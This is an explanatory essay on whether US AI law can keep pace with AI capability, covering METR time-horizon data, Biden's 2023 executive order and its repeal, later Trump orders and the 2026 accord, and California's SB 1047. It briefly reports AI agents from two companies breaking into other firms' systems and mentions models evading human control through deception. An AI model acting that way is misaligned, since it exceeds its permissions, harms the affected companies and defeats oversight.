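# Can AI Regulation Keep Pace with AI Progress? The Record of Legislation in the United States

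## How fast AI advances and how laws are made

Most regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States dates from 2023 or later. In that time, one president issued a broad executive order on AI and his successor repealed it. California, New York, Illinois and Colorado passed AI statutes, and the Commerce Department tightened its limits on exports of AI chips. Congress debated whether to override state laws but passed no general AI law of its own. Most of these measures concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

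A common doubt about AI regulation is that models change faster than any government can follow. Whether this is true depends on how quickly models improve and how long it takes to turn an idea for a law into a requirement that someone enforces.

### The pace of capability

The most widely cited measure of AI progress is the time horizon. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model has a 50% time horizon of two hours if it completes, half the time, tasks that take a skilled human two hours. The two hours describe how hard the task is, and the model itself usually finishes much sooner.

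METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts new values, sets out the procedure. METR pays people with about five years' experience on average in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do more than a hundred self-contained tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve of success against human time. Written out, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t* is

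p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the shorter length at which the curve crosses 80%.

The values have risen substantially. Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, collected most of the values below. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

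| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | late 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR's first paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible faster rate at four months. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days (a little over six months) over the full period, but every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements. The usual figures are still four months for recent years and seven months for the long run.

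The recent values are less reliable than the older ones. METR can locate a model's limit only if its suite contains tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. The 95% confidence interval for that model ran from about 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Forecasting has been difficult too. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in mid-January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, with Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, she called her software forecasts much too conservative, though she warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally.

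METR tried to improve its measurements of AI capabilities by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that progress continues exponentially where a computer can check the answer, but that models remain weaker where the work calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, although the newest models had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

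In a second November finding, four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). They attributed most of the speed-up to AI's own help with the research. Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and METR's access depended on the company's consent.

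The main dispute is how well any of this carries over to ordinary work. METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs and mostly concern software. By its measure, a two-hour task is one that a new hire unfamiliar with the project could do in two hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured the share of research tasks inside the company that its agents (AI systems that carry out a job over many steps) completed on their own. Between March and October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. So in October the task length at which the agents succeeded half the time was still under four hours, whereas the best public model had already reached 12 hours on METR's tasks in February.

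In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the real tasks AI can complete with 80% success are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment in the company's favour for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the well-known forecasts implied.

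I think Naam is right about the level of performance, but the same OpenAI data show rapid improvement. October's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than March's agents did on tasks half as long. Unless the mix of tasks changed, the length of task that agents could handle at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months.

### The pace of law

American law reaches AI companies by four main routes, and they run at very different speeds.

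The quickest route is the executive order, in which the president directs federal agencies to use powers they already have. An order needs no vote and can take effect the day the president signs it, but the next president can revoke it just as fast. A president generally needs a statute's authority to put a wholly new duty on private companies. The Supreme Court enforced that principle in 1952, when it stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills.

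A statute is harder to make and much harder to undo. Both chambers of Congress must pass the same text and the president must sign it, or two thirds of each chamber must override a veto. Bills that have not passed by the end of a two-year Congress expire, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. State legislatures work in a similar way, with a governor who signs or vetoes bills, though some meet for only part of the time. The Texas legislature holds one regular session of 140 days every two years, so a problem that its members overlook in one session can wait two years for the next.

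Agencies write rules to fill in what a statute leaves open. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency ordinarily publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the main ones and publishes a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported that the 16 federal rules it examined took about four years on average, with a range from one year to nearly fourteen. The Act exempts military and foreign affairs from these steps, which is one reason export controls can be issued much faster than other rules.

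Courts act last, and only when someone sues. They interpret statutes, strike down rules that exceed an agency's powers, and can freeze a law while a case continues. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. That makes it riskier for an agency to interpret an old law broadly to cover a new technology, which used to be one way to regulate without waiting for Congress.

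The process of making a statute begins long before the first vote. Somebody has to notice a problem, perhaps through an accident or research, and persuade a legislator that it matters. Staff then draft a bill and choose its definitions, which are a source of much of the difficulty with AI. Committees amend the bill, companies and advocates lobby over it, and both chambers vote. After the bill is signed, its duties usually take effect only after a delay, so that companies can prepare. If the statute leaves details to an agency, the agency then writes rules. Enforcement requires an official with staff, a suspected violation and some months of investigation. If experience shows a mistake in the statute, the legislature has to return to drafting.

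Much of this delay is deliberate. Comment periods bring out facts that the drafters missed, and companies need time to comply with a new law. The stages can also overlap, as when lawmakers begin amending a statute before anyone has to obey it. A government can act within a day or take a decade, depending on the route it uses and how much of the result it wants to last.

### The pacing problem and two dilemmas

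Scholars called the gap between technological and legal change the "pacing problem" well before ChatGPT. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, helped establish the term with *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a 2011 volume he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Marchant argued that legislators write laws as if technology stood still, and that the institutions that would update those laws have become slower. Larry Downes wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally.

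The pacing problem led Marchant to advocate "soft law", meaning standards and codes of conduct that organisations can revise without going through a legislature. Downes, a sceptic of early regulation, saw it as a reason for lawmakers to hold back. One can accept that law lags behind technology without accepting either remedy.

Acting sooner may not help, according to an argument David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission that, early in the twentieth century, thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. He advised preferring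 decisions that are cheap to reverse.

Recent AI policy reports describe a version of Collingridge's dilemma called the "evidence dilemma", a phrase that the first International AI Safety Report used in January 2025. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that a government that responds too early may entrench ineffective policies, while one that waits may leave society open to serious harm. The two dilemmas are closely related, but Collingridge worried that a technology would become too embedded to change, whereas the risk of acting early in the evidence dilemma is that a bad law will. According to the Carnegie report, California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, is partly an attempt to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that later laws can use.

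Both dilemmas assume that waiting brings knowledge, which is only partly true of AI. Incidents do accumulate, and some risks that were hypothetical a few years ago now have documented cases. But models have become harder to measure as they have improved, and the best evidence may be held by a company that prefers not to publish it. Evidence also goes out of date. If a legislature waits two years for better evidence, that evidence may be about models that few people still use. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) explained why the International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, needed an update only nine months after it appeared.

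### What a two-year lag amounts to

Suppose that two years pass between when drafters settle on their picture of AI and when the law's duties begin. If a measure of AI capability doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) over a lag of L months. With a doubling time of seven months, the measure doubles about 3.4 times in two years and grows about 11-fold. With a doubling time of four months, it doubles six times and grows 64-fold. If a model could handle a one-hour task at the start of those two years, its successor at the end could handle an 11-hour task in the first case and a 64-hour task, more than a week and a half of full-time work, in the second.

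Real data fall between the two. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the horizon rose from 4 minutes to 3 hours. That is a 45-fold increase in 29 months, or a doubling time of a little over five months. If AI progress accelerates, the same legislative delay spans more of it. If Anthropic's models really do improve 1.9 times as fast as before, a two-year delay now spans almost four years of progress at the old rate.

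Equal multiples do not mean equal increases in difficulty, however, as Fithian (2026) found by reanalysing 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take a human 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. More than half of the doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fall within that 2-to-30-minute range. The formula in the example is also less reliable over longer periods. With the four-year average for federal rules, it gives increases of 116-fold and 4,096-fold, and no measurement supports the second figure.

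A longer time horizon does not by itself make a law obsolete. Fraud is illegal whether the software used to commit it can work for four minutes or twelve hours, and a duty to report serious incidents applies equally to weak and strong models. Laws become outdated when they depend on particular facts about the technology that change. A rule that takes effect above a fixed amount of training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, depends on compute remaining a fair guide to what a model can do. A rule that relies on a person approving each step depends on the steps being few and slow enough for a person to follow, which was a safer assumption for the chatbots of 2023 than for agents that work unattended for hours.

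## The 2023 executive order, its repeal and what followed

President Joe Biden took the quickest of these routes on 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110. The best public model at the time was GPT-4, with a time horizon of about four minutes. The official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), is 36 pages long and covers consumer protection, privacy, civil rights, jobs and the government's own use of AI. Most of it consists of instructions to federal agencies. Section 4.2, a short passage, mattered most to the companies building frontier models.

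### What the order required

Biden based the companies' duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law that lets the president direct and survey the industries on which national defence depends. He gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require continuing reports from any company developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden's examples of such tasks included helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

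Companies had to report their current and planned training of such models, how they protected it from sophisticated attackers, who held the model's weights (its finished parameters), and how those weights were secured. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find a system's flaws, and what they had done to address the problems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency that writes technical standards, was to publish guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any such tests they had done on biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

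Section 4.2 required companies to disclose this information, but it did not require them to wait for approval or to hold back a model that did badly on a test.

Since a developer cannot easily know before training whether a model will be dangerous, Biden added numerical thresholds. Until Commerce worked out better criteria, the reports were due for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was more than the estimated compute of any model then in use. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster counted if it sat in one data centre, had links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed it would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26. Biden also told Commerce to update the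 criteria regularly, so that the reporting requirement could keep up with the technology without a new order.

The order used another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to direct the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who rented their machines to train large models.

### The deadlines and the reporting rule

The order set deadlines for nearly every task. Agencies had 90 days to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water, and the Treasury had 150 days to publish advice for financial institutions on AI and cybersecurity. The Defense and Homeland Security departments had 180 days to try using AI to find flaws in government software. NIST's guidelines, and an Energy Department plan for testing whether models could help with nuclear or biological threats, were due after 270 days,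 on 26 July 2024.

That July, the White House announced that agencies had finished everything due so far on schedule. The Government Accountability Office gave some independent support to the White House's own assessment in September 2024, when it reported that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the requirements it checked on management and staffing. The office did not check most of the order, including the company reports. Agencies could also meet many of the deadlines by publishing a plan or a proposal, which is much easier than putting a binding rule into force.

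The reporting duty is the best example. In January 2024 the White House said that Commerce had begun using the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers. To make this permanent, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), on 11 September, 317 days after Biden signed the order. "Covered U.S. persons" would report every quarter and answer the bureau's follow-up questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Those with nothing to report would have had to confirm that each quarter, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA,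 a database of AI laws and policies.

Comments closed on 11 October 2024. Donald Trump won the presidential election less than four weeks later, and Commerce never issued a final rule. It does not seem to have formally withdrawn the proposal either. In February 2026, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a page on FR Tracker, a site that follows federal rules, still listed the rule as proposed.

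The bureau could move faster. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide limit on chip exports, without first taking comments on a proposal.

### Repeal, and what outlived it

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden's actions, according to the notes to the federal code in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The 2023 order had lasted 448 days. Over roughly that period, from GPT-4 to o1, the longest time horizon of a public model rose tenfold.

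Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179. It set a policy of American dominance in AI and asked his advisers for an action plan to achieve it. As the text in the Federal Register (2025) shows, he also ordered an immediate review of every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under the old order. That review was necessary because cancelling an order does not by itself cancel what agencies have already done under it. The results were mixed:

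| Part of the 2023 programme | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Company reports on models, clusters and red-team results | Lapsed; the rule to make them permanent never took effect |
| NIST's guidance on generative AI | Survived as voluntary guidance |
| Chief AI officers in federal agencies | Survived under a new White House memorandum of April 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), from June 2025 |

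The AI Safety Institute survived the order's repeal partly because it had never relied on forcing companies to take part. The Commerce Department set it up within NIST days after Biden signed the order, to carry out the testing work, and it examined models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024. The Trump administration could drop the word "safety" from the institute's name and keep the staff and the agreements.

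The order's duties on companies were quick to undo because they rested on the president's instruction, and nobody at Commerce had reason to continue them once a new president had withdrawn it. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a later president could give the same instruction again. Biden could sign the order in a day, but the lasting version of its main duty went through much the same process as any other federal rule, and that process was unfinished when his term ended.

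A final rule would have been harder to remove, because an agency generally has to take comments again before it repeals one. But the Congressional Review Act would still have let the new Congress cancel a rule from the last months of the previous administration by simple majority, and Republicans controlled both chambers in January 2025. To avoid this, Commerce would have had to finish the rule by about the middle of 2024, before it had even published its proposal.

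### The case for repeal and the reply

Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, arguing that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. When Trump replaced it, the White House called its requirements on companies unnecessarily burdensome. Critics could also object to its breadth, because an order covering biological weapons, labour rights and racial equity gave agencies many ways to add requirements later. As training runs grew, a fixed threshold for training compute would also cover more companies every year.

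The other objection concerned the president's power. Congress passed the Defense Production Act to keep the country supplied in wartime. Opponents thought it was a stretch to use that law to collect safety-test results from companies that mostly sell software to the public, especially as Congress had never voted on such a requirement. Unlike Truman when he seized the steel mills, Biden relied on a statute, but it was open to doubt whether the statute reached that far.

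Supporters could reasonably argue that the burden was small, since the binding part required a handful of very rich companies to report information, much of which they were already producing, and did not give the government a veto. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that it needed the reports to know whether the technology was reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and was at limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries. Supporters could also say that the requirement was legal because the Act allows surveys of the industrial base, and the bureau had drafted its proposal as an amendment to its existing rules on such surveys. No court settled the legal question before the repeal, and after *Loper Bright*, Commerce could not have counted on judges to defer to its reading of the Act.

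The legal objection seems the stronger of the two, but it is mainly a reason for Congress to enact the reporting duty, which Congress did not do. When a model then appeared that closely matched one of Biden's examples, the government had no standing rule requiring its developer to report anything.

### The response to Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, but declined to release it to the public. Under Project Glasswing, the company gave access to about 20 selected organisations, later 150, that together ran much of the country's critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Anthropic also said it was working with the federal government because attackers could use the model against American infrastructure.

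The administration's tone changed within weeks. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in April. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's senior economic adviser, said officials were studying an order under which future models would be released only after being proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the market, so the comparison implied far more control than Biden had sought. Hassett thought the testing would probably extend to all AI companies, according to Claims Journal's version of the story (2026), but it was unclear whether it would be compulsory.

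Around the same time, frontier companies signed new agreements with CAISI to have their models evaluated before deployment. On 11 May, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the agreements in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). But it argued that the existing voluntary, largely developer-led arrangement was no longer adequate because of Mythos, and it wanted structured checks before deployment.

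Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the signing that day, saying he disliked "certain aspects of it". He signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) reports that the order set up a voluntary programme that gives the government access to "covered frontier models" 30 days in advance. Officials would use the models to scan federal systems and critical infrastructure for weaknesses. Developers and the government would also choose trusted partners to receive the models early.

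The June order created no licensing scheme, and Trump had language added to prevent anyone from reading one into it. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* quotes the clause, under which nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. The order directed federal agencies to build a programme that AI companies could choose not to join.

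PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) makes the two orders sound more alike than they were. Biden's order required companies to submit reports but did not ask for their models, while Trump's asked companies to provide their models voluntarily before release. The government could learn more about a model under Trump's order if the developer cooperated, but Biden's would have been more useful with a developer that preferred not to. Anthropic was cooperating, so the lack of a reporting requirement probably made little difference in the case of Mythos.

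According to the law firm King & Spalding, members of Congress disagreed over whether a voluntary programme was enough. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, supported testing in voluntary partnership with the companies and wanted the National Security Agency to lead it. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said he "would go farther" and make reporting and monitoring mandatory, through a bill he had written with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal.

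Two other federal actions were relevant to Mythos. On 5 June the administration issued NSPM-11, a national security memorandum on AI. The government also issued a directive to Anthropic, which Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* treats as a recall. Federal officials could therefore put pressure on a single company, but they did so case by case. The European Union's experience suggests the same. Around 1 June it reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, which according to PPC Land required American permission.

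Trump signed the June order 56 days after the announcement of Mythos. That was extremely fast for the American government, and less than half the four months in which AI time horizons have lately been doubling. Even so, Anthropic released two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, a week after he signed an order built around 30 days' notice.

### The White House Accord

That summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Trump again chose a voluntary response, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence'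 accord* in Hindustan Times. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign.

Each company agreed to four layers of control. It would monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It would also make sure the models did not break into other systems. An internal team would check that this monitoring worked, as would an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members would receive the reports and see that the company fixed any problems.

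The accord went further on paper than Biden's order, which did not require outside auditors or board committees, but it has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither appoints a common auditor nor fixes a method of testing, so each company chooses who examines it and, to a large extent, how. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the president's terms to the industry as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

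The companies settled some of the details on 3 December, when they met administration officials and agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they undertook to form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for their controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are to follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. If they meet these dates, the main measures will be in place about four months after the signing, though they face no legal penalty for missing them.

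### The Super Intelligence Force and the renamed testing centre

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents other than statutes. The order also called for a proposed federal definition of the term within 60 days. Much of what followed was renaming. For example, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office, and its existing programmes continued unchanged, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

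On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, which now coordinates federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, alongside the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and Wiles and adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its first task is to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and the role the government should play, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. The force will also review how companies report hacks and other AI incidents and suggest how agencies could respond better under their existing powers.

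The Force is a committee of officials with other full-time jobs. Its charter and the announcement could not give it any power over private companies that Congress had not already granted, though some members have such powers in their own agencies. The Justice Department has since created its own task force to coordinate AI-related investigations and prosecutions, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force absorbed a group formed in January after Trump's Executive Order 14365, which called for legal challenges to state AI laws. Its duties include advising on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation".

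The government's own AI testers have become weaker. CAISI has been renamed a second time, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre's director left within days of being hired in April and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this will let politics shape the findings, but others think it could bring the centre more attention and money.

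This matters for the accord because the administration has not explained how it will check whether the companies keep their promises. CAISSI is the obvious candidate to do so, but it has no permanent head, and the companies are hiring their own auditors. If the 120 days run from the announcement, Clayton's report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the accord's last deadline.

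## California's SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

In 2024 California came close to enacting an AI safety statute, which would have been harder to undo than Biden's order. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on 7 February. Both chambers passed it at the end of August. It reached Governor Gavin Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September. If he had signed it, most of its duties would have begun on 1 January 2025, 19 days before Trump revoked Biden's order.

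California has more influence over frontier AI than any other state because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

### Which models the bill covered

Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a "covered model" had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order, and that computing had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier version, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), described the models it covered as so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist".

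A separate rule applied to fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's full duties if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on computing, and otherwise had none.

The cost condition partly answered the objection that a fixed compute threshold covers more companies every year. Spending $100 million on 10^26 operations works out at 10^18 operations per dollar. Once a dollar bought more than that, a developer could have passed 10^26 operations for less than $100 million and stayed outside the law. Falling prices would therefore have raised the effective compute threshold without any action by the state. But algorithmic efficiency also improves, so a few years later a model as capable as the first covered ones might have cost far less than $100 million to train, and the bill would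 not have covered it.

Wiener's bill also required the Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, to update the compute figures by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The agency had to consider how much compute had gone into models that turned out to be dangerous, and what thresholds the federal government used. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved the agency's regulations before they took effect. Its nine members were to include experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, and one member each from the AI industry and the open-source community. The agency and the board could change the compute figures, but only the legislature could lower the $100 million floor.

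### What developers would have had to do

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if its actions would be a crime when done by a person. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

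Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, and be able to promptly stop its training and shut down every copy under the developer's control. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms and handle later modifications to the model, and when it would order a shutdown. It had to put senior staff in charge of following the protocol, review the protocol every year, and publish a copy with trade secrets and dangerous details removed. The state attorney general could ask for the full version.

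Before releasing the model or putting it to commercial use, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards. Unlike Biden's order, the bill barred the developer from releasing the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

The remaining duties continued for as long as the model was in use:

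- From 2026, the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance, publish a redacted report and give the attorney general the full one on request.
- A chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a yearly statement of compliance.
- The developer had to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it.

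SB 1047 would have required companies running large computing clusters to identify any customer who rented enough capacity to train a covered model, ask whether the customer intended to do so, and be able to shut down the machines.

The bill protected employees from retaliation if they took concerns to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner. The protection also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks, and it applied to warnings about models too small for the bill's other rules. Developers also had to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who used it a monthly update.

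An employee harmed by a breach of these protections could ask a court for a temporary order, but only the attorney general could seek fines or damages under the bill. For a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for later violations. For a model that only just met the cost condition, the maximum fines were about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages or ask a court to order a company to stop. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare its protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. The legal standard would therefore have risen as industry practice improved, without a new statute.

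### The amendments of 2024

Wiener published an outline of his bill in September 2023, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024, and tech companies became much more vocal over the following months.

In June the Assembly's privacy committee strengthened the bill. It removed an exemption for developers who could show in advance that a model would lack hazardous abilities, and it added outside audits. In August, shortly before the final votes, Wiener made a longer list of changes, mostly in the industry's favour. The June analysis and the final text differ as follows:

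| | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Existing agency under a nine-member board |
| Developer's standard | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" |
| Fines on developers | Possible before any harm | Only for harm or an imminent threat |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Safety protocol | Copy to the new division | Redacted copy to the public, full copy to the attorney general on request |

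Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives the reasons for the changes. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so he had reason to present them as improvements. He explained that Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division because critics feared too much bureaucracy, and moved its three main jobs to an existing agency. "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" because nobody can foresee everything a model will do, and because courts already apply the reasonable care standard in ordinary injury cases. Developers no longer had to specify their tests before training, because they refine their tests as they go. Wiener also removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications and a rule requiring developers and cloud companies to charge uniform prices.

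The limit on fines followed a request from Anthropic. In a letter of 23 July, the company asked lawmakers to hold developers responsible for causing catastrophes and not to enforce the rules before any harm occurred, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, thought the August amendments were more about "optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers. The change to fines was substantial, however, because a company that neglected its protocol but caused no harm would no longer have paid anything. The attorney general could still have asked a court to intervene if the danger was serious enough.

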